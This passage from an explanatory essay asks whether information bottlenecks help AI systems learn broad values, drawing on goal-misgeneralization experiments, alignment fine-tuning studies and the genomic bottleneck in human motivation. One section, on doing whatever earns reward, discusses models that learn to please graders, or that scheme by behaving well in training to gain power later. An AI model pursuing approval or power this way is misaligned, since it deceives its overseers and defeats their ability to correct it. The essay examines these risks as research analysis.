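von Rad and colleagues also found some support for weighting. The pruning methods they used decide which weights to keep by running sample text through the model. When the team replaced the usual web text with reasoning problems, a pruned Llama model's score on school mathematics rose from 37% to 55%, compared with 77% before pruning. The number of weights was the same, so the choice of examples made the difference. Examples of rare moral exceptions might protect those exceptions in the same way, although the team tried this only for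 reasoning, and it brought no significant gain with quantization.

### The agent that went right

Weighting does nothing if every training case fits both the intended value and a different one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this problem with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to go right.

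They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They expected it to happen when the wrong goal uses simpler features than the intended one or brings reward more often along the way. "Go right" sounds shorter than "find the coin", which requires recognising a coin. But nobody measured the description length of either goal inside the network, and the experiment had no deliberate bottleneck. It shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but only suggests that a tighter limit would make this more likely.

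Later work has confirmed the result and made the problem easier to fix. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the altered levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent, and the small difference may just reflect better dodging. Another agent, which kept learning in the altered levels without rewards, went back for coins it had passed. Langosco and colleagues also greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

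A model with the wrong goal needs a different repair from one with crude values. A crudely honest model still aims at honesty but has lost some exceptions, and a wider channel could restore them. The CoinRun agent had learned to go right, which is a different goal from "get the coin" and not a less detailed version of it. A wider channel wouldn't have corrected the agent, because going right already earned full reward in training. It needed training levels in which going right didn't lead to the coin. A customer-service model that had learned to repeat the company manual would likewise need training conversations in which the manual was wrong.

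The two problems do share some arithmetic. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training in which a fraction α of levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. If the most an agent can score per level is 1, pursuing the wrong goal lowers its average score by at most α. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score therefore can't rule out the wrong goal when α is no larger than ε. A rare level is like a rare exception because ignoring either one lowers the score very little.

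Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse in three maze games. In one game, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The thresholds in the other two games were about 10% and 1%. The team also tried methods that choose levels with high regret, which is the gap between the reward the agent got and the most it could have got. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods show it more of those levels. In the corner game, the mouse went for the cheese with all of these methods, even when only 1% of levels had it elsewhere.

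This is a form of weighting by stakes that doesn't require anyone to list the important cases beforehand. The strongest version worked in every game, even when the goals differed in only one level in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. With a cruder estimate of that score, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare cases. That reward is easy to determine when the goal is for a mouse to reach cheese, but graders may well disagree about what to tell a frightened patient.

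Language-model agents can also be influenced by objects they no longer need. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always fetched a key when it needed to unlock a door. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still influenced the agent's behaviour. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

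### Doing whatever earns reward

A model that understands its own training may learn a much more general wrong goal, which is to do whatever gets rewarded. Alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith have examined the argument that such a model could encode this goal very compactly. A capable model may already represent how its graders judge answers, since this helps it score well. To adopt reward as a goal, it would only have to point to that representation and wouldn't need a separate account of honesty and its exceptions.

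The earlier customer-service figures show why MDL might select this goal. The best honesty rule there took 313 bits, including corrections for ten verdicts. If the model can predict the graders perfectly, "Say whatever the graders will approve of" needs no corrections, because it matches even the verdicts they got wrong. MDL would then select that rule at any length below 313 bits. A narrower bottleneck wouldn't help unless the honesty rule was the shorter of the two.

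Such a model wouldn't be crude. It might reproduce every exception the graders recognised, and its goal would apply in every situation it encountered. It could therefore look broad and robust until it reached a situation where the honest answer wasn't the one graders would approve of.

The argument also applies to scheming, in which a model pursues some other long-term goal and behaves well in training because this helps it gain power later. Many different goals would give a model that motive, so training could in principle produce one with a very short description.

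One objection is that honesty may also take few bits to encode. A model trained on human writing already has a concept of honesty, so specifying it as a goal might take only a few more bits than specifying reward. In that case, the graders' mistakes would matter more than the length of the goal's encoding. If the graders always rewarded honesty, exceptions included, aiming for approval would fit their verdicts no better than aiming for honesty.

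*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises a problem for the scheming version in particular. A schemer has to keep working out that good behaviour serves its real goal, and to stay ready to stop behaving well if it doesn't. Training never uses that readiness, so it may disappear and leave a model that simply seeks reward. Redwood Research considers reward-seeking plausible but far from certain. A patchwork of narrower motives could earn just as much reward, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the same point about several rival accounts of what AI systems will want. All of them are consistent with good behaviour in training, so which one turns out to be right depends on what else the training process favours. It may partly favour motives with short descriptions, but ordinary training doesn't measure description length, and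 a motive with a short description may still be hard for it to find.

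## The view that the decoder matters more than the bottleneck

Whether honesty or approval has the shorter description depends on the decoder. On this view, a limit on information does little by itself to determine which value passes through. It favours whichever value the decoder can express with a short description, and that value may be good or bad.

Suppose two pretrained models each have room for 10 bits about what to pursue. With these invented code lengths, the same limit produces opposite values:

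| | "Help the person" | "Please the rater" |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder A | 8 bits | 20 bits |
| Decoder B | 20 bits | 8 bits |

Only helping fits within the limit with decoder A, and only pleasing fits with decoder B. If the limit were 25 bits, either value would fit with either decoder, and which one a model learned would depend on the training data.

The outcome depends more on the decoder under a tight cap on length than under a length penalty, because enough data can outweigh a penalty. Decoder A encodes "help the person" in 12 fewer bits than the alternative. Under MDL, if each conversation that contradicts "help the person" takes 5 bits to correct, three such conversations are enough to outweigh that advantage. With a 10-bit cap, three thousand wouldn't be enough, because the alternative wouldn't fit.

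In theory, the description lengths of a thing in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this constant can be arbitrarily large. A constant that hardly matters for a description of a billion bits can easily be much longer than a description of 10 bits.

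### Two models with the same lessons

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) reports an experiment close to the two-decoder example. The task was to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. Before fine-tuning, one model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and another on as many tokens about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both were then fine-tuned on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the profit motive always favoured the same ship.

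When the two motives conflicted in later tests, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The lessons were identical, so the difference came from what each model had read beforehand.

The team then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model's charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, and the second model's profit choices fell from 92% to 46%. The decoder had determined the motive only while the data favoured neither. It seems to give one motive an advantage of a few bits rather than strictly limit which motive a model can learn, although nobody measured how many bits either motive took.

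The training method mattered too. In a different model, reading about the charter made a 34% difference after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

### A direction for "elephant"

A commenter on the forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cited emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave broadly. For example, a model that has learned to write bad code may also give false medical advice and praise Hitler. Researchers can often control this misbehaviour with one or a few directions in the model's activations. The commenter took this as a sign that a very small part of the model governs morality, and hoped that the effects of training on good behaviour might spread just as widely.

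Another commenter replied with the elephant comparison mentioned earlier, and a rough calculation supports it. If a model has a million concepts and gives each a code of the same length, each code needs about 20 bits. The codes for "goodness" and "elephant" are equally long, so their length doesn't indicate how complicated either concept is.

The first commenter admitted being "a bit glib" and agreed that the model's idea of goodness is stored in the weights that the direction acts on. But the commenter thought this idea couldn't be enormous, since an eight-billion-parameter model takes up about eight gigabytes, including everything else it has learned. This is a weak limit, because eight gigabytes is eight million times the 1,000 bytes in Yudkowsky's illustration.

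The commenter also expected fewer than ten components to account for most of the variation in how people judge actions. Even if that is right, each component could have a long description.

Another commenter questioned whether the genetic bottleneck explains much. Any effective learning algorithm needs a strong preference for simple solutions, so human values might tend towards simplicity even without a small genome. And a simple reward function doesn't guarantee simple values, because a mind also learns from complicated experience.

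### Why simplicity can't separate wants from mistakes

The decoder also matters when an AI tries to learn people's values by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what someone wants and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate the two, and argued that preferring short explanations doesn't solve the problem.

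They represent a person's behaviour as a policy, π, which gives an action for every situation. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p, which includes the person's biases and lapses, turns those wants into actions. A pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

Suppose a man says he wants to quit smoking but smokes most evenings. All of these explanations fit everything he does:

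| What he wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| To quit | Sensibly, except that he gives in to evening cravings |
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed routine whatever he wants |
| To avoid doing exactly what he does | He always picks the option he likes least |
| The opposite of quitting | He reverses each want, then plans as in the first row |

Watching him for longer won't help, because every row predicts the same actions in every situation. Preferring short explanations has two problems.

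The middle three rows are nearly as short as any explanation can be. Applying p to R gives π for every pair that explains the man, so no pair can be much shorter than π itself. "He wants to do whatever π prescribes" adds only a few bits to π, and the other two are just as easy to construct.

The last row is about as long as the first, because its two minus signs take hardly any bits to write. If −p is the planner that reverses a want before acting on it, the signs cancel, and (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. An AI that adopted the last row would try to keep the man smoking.

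Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the first row is *longer* than the middle three. It has to specify the size of every bias, for example that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about which choices are irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, so a particular set of judgements seems to contain information that the behaviour doesn't.

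One objection is that the first row's complexity counts against it only if the row is longer than the shortest program that produces the man's behaviour. If his behaviour really comes from a wish to quit and a weakness for evening cigarettes, that program may well compute it from those two things. The middle rows would then contain the first row plus a little extra, so simplicity would narrowly favour the sensible explanation.

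Another objection is that the argument would also rule out physics. "The laws are that whatever happens, happens" fits every observation, yet physicists still rely on simplicity. But predictions are enough for much of physics, and every row of the table correctly predicts what the smoker does. An AI meant to help him also has to know which part of the explanation describes his values.

The last row is harder to dismiss, because it is never more than a few bits longer than the first. The man's statement that he wants to quit is also behaviour, so it counts against the last row only if an observer assumes that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They infer that humans must share some of them, since people often agree about who is acting irrationally.

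Their result also depends on the language of description. They acknowledge that in some languages the sensible explanation is just "0" and all the others are extremely long. A model pretrained on human writing may be a mild version of such a language, because novels and advice columns are full of explanations of behaviour in terms of wants and lapses. If the first row took 8 bits in that model and the double reversal in the last row added 4, a 10-bit cap would keep the first row and exclude the last. A bottleneck could then help, but only because the decoder's assumptions made the sensible explanation shorter.

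### Why a small update can give way

A value that can be specified in few bits might also be easy to erase. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. They claim that further fine-tuning disproportionately undoes alignment training, which uses far less data than pretraining.

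Their theorem treats a language model as a compressor of three datasets: a large one for pretraining (D₁), a small one for alignment (D₂) and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning (D₃). Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both of the older datasets less well, and

rate of loss on D₂ ≈ constant × k × rate of loss on D₁

With ten trillion tokens of pretraining data and 100 million of alignment data, k would be 100,000. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

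The theorem concerns the ratio between the losses, not their size. In the proof's formulas, the loss on D₂ shrinks roughly as 1/k and the loss on D₁ as 1/k². A greater imbalance therefore makes alignment more fragile relative to pretraining, but doesn't imply a large absolute loss. The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, whereas developers usually fine-tune in stages. It also assumes that the probabilities of texts follow the same heavy-tailed distribution in every dataset, which Ji and colleagues call the theorem's main limitation.

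The experiments are more informative. In one, the team saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were large, such as 0.167 against 0.235 for Llama2-7B on general instructions. On safety data, the same model's losses were nearly equal when its first and third versions were compared, at 0.285 against 0.288. A lower loss might also just mean that the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

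In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their safety declined faster and ended up lower. Their higher starting point could explain the faster decline, but not why they ended up less safe. The decline slowed as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

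The pull doesn't seem to work only against good behaviour. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they reversed the order on film reviews, training models to write negative ones first and positive ones afterwards. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends this to data that cause emergent misalignment, and reports a rapid return to baseline however long the first stage of training lasted. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea to individual training examples. Examples are most likely to trigger a return when what they teach differs most from the aligned model's predictions.

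None of this shows that values stored in few bits fade fastest, because the theorem is about the amount of training data. A value that takes a million examples to teach might still take only 10 bits to store. How long a value lasts probably depends more on which other values have short codes under the same decoder. If "help the person" takes 8 bits and "flatter the person" takes 9, a little further training could replace the first with the second. Replacing it should be much harder if every alternative takes at least 50 bits. Elasticity would even help preserve a value close to the model's pretrained behaviour, since the pull towards that behaviour would tend to restore it.

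### When the decoder already has good concepts

Supporters of bottlenecks have a strong reply that accepts nearly all of this. If the decoder already has good concepts, a tight limit may be what makes the model use them. The limit leaves too little room to build a new rule that matches the graders' quirks, so the model can only select a concept it already has.

The LessWrong commenter beren defends the premise about good concepts, arguing that language models already represent human values well, so fine-tuning doesn't have to specify them from scratch. In beren's words, the values "merely have to be given primacy". This wouldn't work for an arbitrary morality that is absent from human writing, but few developers want to teach one.

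With decoder A, a limit could help. Suppose graders mark 10,000 conversations and get 10 wrong by rewarding answers that please them but don't help the person. Under MDL, "help the person" takes 8 bits to describe plus 133 bits for the 10 corrections, at 13.3 bits each as before, for a total of 141. "Please the rater" takes 20 bits and needs no corrections, so MDL selects it. A 10-bit cap on the value's description excludes "please the rater" and leaves "help the person", even though that fits the data less well. With decoder B, the same cap would guarantee the wrong value.

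The cap would therefore protect the model from its graders' mistakes, but not from errors in its own concepts. If its concept of helping were slightly wrong, only 2 bits would remain to correct it. A model whose concept already covered patients who don't want to hear a prognosis would need no bits to learn that exception, while a model whose concept didn't cover them would have too few. beren thinks that current models' values generalize reasonably well but tend to be overzealous, which sounds like a mild case of crudeness.

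*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution than misbehaviour confined to the training task. If the training data were harmful, a bottleneck that favours efficient solutions would presumably favour general misbehaviour too.

A model can have a concept without acting on it. When Baines and colleagues let a charter-trained model reason before choosing a ship, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, and then chose the most profitable ship anyway.

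They also tested whether a model would follow rules that fine-tuning had left out. Their charter had seven clauses, all covered in the earlier reading, but fine-tuning demonstrated only five. The model followed those five almost perfectly. Reading about the charter raised its compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The effect was weaker when the reading gave general descriptions instead of demonstrations of those two clauses. The models had apparently learned something between "follow the charter" and "follow these five rules".

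Baines and colleagues didn't vary the size of the adapter in that comparison, but doing so would test the reply directly. If a tight limit makes a model use concepts it already has, models with smaller adapters should follow the two missing clauses more often than models with larger ones after the same reading and lessons. If both follow the clauses equally often, the reading explains the result and the limit adds little.

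## Human motivation and the small size of the genome

A small adapter can build on what a model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, but a genome has nothing comparable to build on because the brain that will act on it hasn't grown yet. Even so, people end up with values such as friendship and fairness, which guide them in situations their ancestors never met. In a forum post, Gunnar_Zarncke credits evolution's low-bandwidth channels with keeping human values simple enough to learn. If those channels also made the values broad, people would be the best existing example of a helpful bottleneck.

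### What fits in a genome

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of about 100 million base pairs, which can hold about 200 million bits. A table with one bit for every possible connection between its neurons takes 302², or about 91,000 bits, so the genome has room for about 2,000 such tables. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that this genome could list all of the worm's wiring. They put the capacity of the human genome at a billion bits, far fewer than the 10¹⁵ or more needed to list the cortex's connections.

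Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, had already found a similar gap for the whole brain. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10¹⁴ connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵. The genome's three billion base pairs hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is too few by a factor of about 600,000. (Shuvaev and colleagues' lower figure for the genome is only an order of magnitude.)

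The genome must therefore hold rules for growing a brain instead of a list of connections. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is very short and can wire up a grid of any size. Zador hypothesizes that the genome's small size acts as a regularizer, a constraint that keeps a learner from fitting the accidents of its training data. Here the training data are the lives of an animal's ancestors. Rules short enough to fit in the genome tend to be generic, which makes them more likely to suit new tasks. Zador's example is the visual and auditory cortex, which have similar wiring despite their different functions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likewise describes evolution as lossy compression of ancestral experience. Experiments such as *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) have tried the idea on artificial networks.

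The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human. Zador takes this as a hint that the limit on genome size is useful, since the human genome could have been much larger. But it could also mean that the limit hardly matters. Space in the genome may not be scarce, since a fish can carry that much DNA and much of the human genome has no known function.

These figures are also for wiring, not values. Yudkowsky's illustrative 1,000 bytes of values would fit into 10⁹ bits 125,000 times over. A genome far too small to specify the wiring of a cortex could still specify a great many values, if they could be encoded in a form a growing brain could use.

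### Why genes can't point to "death"

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that the genome doesn't directly specify most human values. Most people fear death, for example, but children have to learn what death is, and the neurons that come to represent it probably won't be in a predictable place. The genome therefore can't contain an instruction to connect those neurons to fear. A developer who wants an AI to value trees has the same problem before training, because nobody knows where in the network the concept of a tree will form.

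Turner applies this to thoughts about family, status, cheating and much else. Genes can hardwire reactions to sensory signals because nerve fibres from the eye arrive at predictable places, so a crude face detector is feasible, but a detector for "my friend is in trouble" probably isn't. Turner concludes that human values develop from fairly simple innate circuitry.

Turner uses people blind from birth to answer the possible reply that learned concepts might settle in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. Their brains are organized very differently, so a circuit that relied on the usual location of the concept of a person would fail in them, yet they care about other people. Turner at first gave less than a 4% chance that genes have some workaround, raised this to about 8% after a discussion with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

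If Turner is right, a genome is a very different bottleneck from an adapter or a written principle. The genome is fixed before the brain learns its concepts, so it can't refer to them with any number of bits. A tight limit on the genome's size therefore can't improve generalization by making the brain select a good concept it already has, as such a limit might in a pretrained model.

Turner's critics think that genes have more control than this. Animals had brain circuits for regulating hunger, mating and responses to danger long before they had a large cortex. When newer parts of the brain learned to predict the bodily states involved, the concepts they formed would have been tied to these old circuits from the start. The thought of a stranger with a knife, for example, can set off the old fear response. Turner accepts that some of this happens but doubts that it gives genes reliable access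 to abstract concepts.

### Circuits that steer a learner

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes how simple circuits could produce complicated motives. He divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, starts with no knowledge. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that react to the senses and send training signals to the learning system. Human and squirrel cortexes run broadly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's steering system might reward burying nuts, while a human's might reward winning respect.

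Each system processes the senses separately. A mouse has an innate circuit that makes it run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. The circuit can't rely on the visual cortex, because the cortex has to learn its patterns and might not learn that one.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes explains how a crude detector can give rise to a broad fear:

1. An innate circuit notices something that moves like a spider and makes the body tense.
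2. The same circuit draws attention to the spider, so that the learning system is thinking about the spider and not about a pop singer.
3. A predictor in the learning system comes to associate that thought with the tension.
4. The predictor can then trigger the tension by itself, for instance when someone says there is a spider behind you.

The learning system has broadened the fear to cover cases the innate circuit can't detect. The innate circuit still responds only to certain shapes and movements, so it would miss a venomous spider that looked odd and kept still. Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors but considers the detailed proposals about social instincts speculative.

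Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, find that the steering system looks very complicated, though it might be expected to look simple if evolution had compressed human drives into a few general aims. They draw on atlases of the mouse brain that sort its cells by which genes are active. The cortex and other learning regions have huge numbers of neurons but reuse much the same cell types. The greatest variety is in the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby regions, where many small areas have cell types of their own.

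Chen and Macosko compare these regions to the part of a company's software that handles tax rules, where programmers have to write out every special case. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence without letting food into the airway. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itch, nausea or a state like loneliness. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a similar 2016 proposal that evolution gave the brain many specific training goals for different parts of the cortex.

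This evidence fits Zador's hypothesis about wiring but not its extension to values. The part of the brain that learns seems to come from a short, reusable set of instructions, but the part that determines what animals want looks more like a long list of special cases, which a narrow bottleneck should have removed. However, counting cell types doesn't measure information in bits, and many of the types handle reflexes rather than motives. Byrnes's work also inspired this interpretation, so the two aren't independent.

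### What "genomic bottleneck" means

People who discuss the genomic bottleneck often have different limits in mind. Each would suggest a different lesson for AI:

| Proposed limit | Main difficulty | How a developer might copy it |
|---|---|---|
| The genome stores too few bits | Much larger genomes exist | Train fewer parameters |
| Genes act only through development | Some inherited behaviour is very specific | Reward simple cues instead of stating goals |
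| Learning doesn't flow back into genes | Culture gets around it | Discard what each model learns and start again |

The argument for indirect control is that genes can make a child more interested in people but can't install the rules of addition. But inherited behaviour can be quite detailed. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. So indirect control doesn't keep behaviour general, although it may make some things much harder to encode than others.

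A participant in one online discussion of the term argued that the real limit is that nothing an animal learns is written back into its genome. A wolf may spend years learning to hunt, but none of that learning enters the DNA its pups inherit. Only differences in survival and reproduction change the genes, and they do so slowly. This would limit how quickly information enters the genome, however much the genome could hold.

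Another participant thought that all these limits contribute, along with the burden of maintaining a large genome. That participant said that evidence that passing on more information isn't very useful would count against the idea. Zador gives a reason why it sometimes isn't useful. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. It makes sense to leave their location out of the genome even if there is plenty of room for it.

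Only the genome's shortage of storage directly resembles the bottleneck a small adapter imposes. Indirect control affects which values genes can express at all, and the lack of a route back to the genome affects how fast they can change. If either of those explains why human values generalize, giving a model fewer trainable parameters wouldn't reproduce the benefit.

### Cheap cues and where they misfire

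Some innate motives rely on cues so simple that encoding them must take far fewer bits than encoding a full account of their usefulness. These motives offer a more direct test of the claim that short codes produce broad values. To judge whether a cue is crude, we need an intended value to compare it with. Evolution has no intentions, so the closest substitute is whatever made the cue useful to an animal's ancestors.

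Goslings and chicks imprint on a conspicuous object that they see soon after hatching, which in nature is nearly always their mother, and follow it. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes puts the critical period for goslings at 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and notes that without their mother they may follow a boot or a box. The cue is therefore a noticeable object nearby at the right time, and it fails when that object isn't the mother.

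Byrnes suggests that a simple innate detector trains a more discriminating one during those hours, after which the training stops. This possible mechanism, which hasn't been established, would explain how a gosling can learn to recognise one particular goose, whose appearance its genes couldn't have specified. The gosling uses crude criteria to choose what to follow, but then recognises it precisely. The attachment is robust, since it persists even if the object is a boot. It isn't especially broad, because a gosling attached to its mother doesn't treat every goose as a mother.

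**Supernormal stimuli.** Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call an artificial object that produces a stronger response than the natural one a supernormal stimulus. The chicks seem to respond to a few features of a bill, such as redness and thinness, even when there is no gull. A chick that could choose between many objects would therefore tend to choose one that provides no food.

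Chen and Macosko describe a similar problem in humans, whose innate drives towards energy-rich food and social approval can be triggered by processed sugar and social media without the benefits that once came with them. A liking for sweetness generalizes broadly, since it applies at once to foods that no ancestor ever tasted. But like the crudely honest model's rule, it also applies where it does harm. They use caribou as an example of robustness doing harm. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants grow earlier, but the herds still migrate at the same time of year and miss the best grazing.

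The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that living closely with someone in early childhood reduces later sexual interest in them. Children who grow up together usually share parents, so this would mostly reduce interest between siblings. But it should also reduce interest between unrelated people who grew up together, and fail to reduce it between siblings who grew up apart.

Israeli kibbutzim once raised unrelated children together in small groups. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages of people from kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same group. None of those couples had spent all of their first six years together. But the sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed 60 people who grew up on kibbutzim, and many remembered being attracted to others in their group. Shor and Simchai think social pressure within these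 close groups discouraged such relationships. Peers whom the whole community saw as siblings might avoid marrying each other even if they felt no aversion.

Taiwanese "minor marriages" provide better evidence, because families arranged them regardless of how the couple felt. A family would adopt a young girl, raise her with their son and later marry the two. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who had met as adults. Critics replied that minor marriages had low status and that families often treated adopted girls badly. That could explain much of the difference, but it explains less well why the effect was strongest for girls adopted before about the age of three. Overall, the evidence suggests that early contact has some real effect, though probably a weaker one than complete aversion.

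If so, the cue is crude, because it doesn't distinguish a sister from an unrelated girl in the same house. Laws and religions also forbid sex between siblings who grew up apart, and people may condemn incest between people they will never meet. Childhood contact alone can't explain this broader value, which also depends on culture and reasoning.

Sympathy may be the most favourable case for a simple innate source of motivation. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes proposes that a single circuit makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. Through learning, the feeling extends to friends who are far away and eventually to principles such as preventing suffering in any sentient being. It can also extend to teddy bears, yet people may not feel it for slaves, enemies or anyone else they manage not to see as human. Because others' suffering is unpleasant, the circuit also gives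 people a reason to look away from it. Byrnes thinks a desire for approval partly counteracts this, because people like to imagine others admiring their compassion. If this account is right, sympathy extends widely but unreliably, and works as well as it does partly because of a second drive.

Social status is a possible counterexample to Turner's argument. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that natural selection somehow gave people a reliable ability to learn what status is and a strong desire for it. Status doesn't look like a simple sensory cue, since people seek it even on internet forums, where nobody can see their faces. Byrnes's explanation is that genes supply a desire to feel liked or admired, and people learn what earns admiration where they live. This would explain how the motive transfers so well without genes having to specify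 what status is. A motive that transfers well isn't necessarily good, though, since people can win admiration for cruelty in a group that admires it.

### What experience and culture add

The main objection to treating people as evidence for bottlenecks is that a short reward function doesn't limit the complexity of the values learned from it. Suppose someone had a complete copy of a person's genome and a record of everything that had happened to the person. In principle, they could work out the person's values by simulation. If K is description length, then

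K(values) ≤ K(genome) + K(experience) + constant

where the constant covers the simulation program. A small genome shrinks only one term. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, at two per second. If each update stored one bit, an invented figure, they would hold slightly more than Shuvaev and colleagues' estimate for the entire genome.

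Culture also adds information. The same essay calculates that if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns reaches the next, cultural information would still build up about 100,000 times faster than genetic information. These are rough guesses about speed and don't measure how many bits of values anyone has, but they show why the size of the genome can't settle the question.

The inequality gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that learned values are complicated. Chen and Macosko mention a chess program that learned extremely intricate strategies from a reward of just +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program's goal was still simple, and only its means of reaching that goal were complex. People seem to differ, because they come to want many of the means for their own sake. According to Byrnes, a concept that is active just before a reward starts to seem good in itself,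 which is how someone can want world peace as well as a nap. People can gain more of these desires with experience even if their reward circuits stay the same.

The innate part still matters. Byrnes observes that some sociopaths understand people and society well but seem to lack the usual social instincts, so living in a culture that values kindness evidently isn't enough to make everyone kind. Innate circuits also keep training people throughout life. Byrnes argues that a desire fades if it stops predicting reward, so lasting desires have to keep matching some real pattern in the reward function. Human values may therefore be robust because they are constantly reinforced, not because they come from a short code. A language model whose weights are fixed after training gets no such reinforcement.

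Continued learning also weakens the usual comparison between ancestral and modern humans, which treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern one as a test under distribution shift. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that each person learns afresh in their own surroundings. A hunter-gatherer and an office worker are the results of two separate training runs with similar genes. If both value friendship, the innate circuits can apparently produce that value in very different environments, but this doesn't show that a value learned in one environment would persist in another. Adults who move from a remote village to a large city would be a closer test, although they keep learning too.

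The human case can show that a fairly small innate specification is compatible with broad values when a powerful learner also has years of experience and a culture to learn from, but not that the small size made the values broad, because there are no people with larger specifications to compare. The genome of *C. elegans* has plenty of room to specify its wiring, but the worm's narrow range of behaviour is weak evidence about bottlenecks because it has only 302 neurons. A fair comparison would change the size of the genome and keep the brain, the lessons and the surroundings the same, which researchers can do only with artificial networks.

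## Compressed networks and transfer to new tasks

Shuvaev and colleagues made this kind of comparison by forcing the weights of artificial networks through a much smaller code, then measuring how well the networks performed and how quickly they learned something new. Most of their tasks involved recognising images, which has little to do with values. But in one task, an agent could earn its reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

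### How a small network can generate a large one

The method uses two networks. The p-network (p for phenotype) does the task, and the much smaller g-network (g for genome) generates its weights. Every neuron in the p-network has a label consisting of binary digits. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs one number, the weight of the connection between them. Training alternates between the two networks:

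1. The p-network starts with random weights and trains briefly on its task.
2. The g-network trains to reproduce the p-network's new weights from the neurons' labels.
3. The g-network outputs a weight for every connection, and these replace the p-network's weights.
4. The p-network trains briefly from this new starting point, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The team ran 500 rounds on handwritten digits, with 10,000 images in each round. The g-network is too small to reproduce every weight exactly, so each round discards much of what the p-network learned that doesn't follow a pattern in the labels. The resulting code can generate a network that works before any further training, much as a genome gives a newborn animal some abilities at birth.

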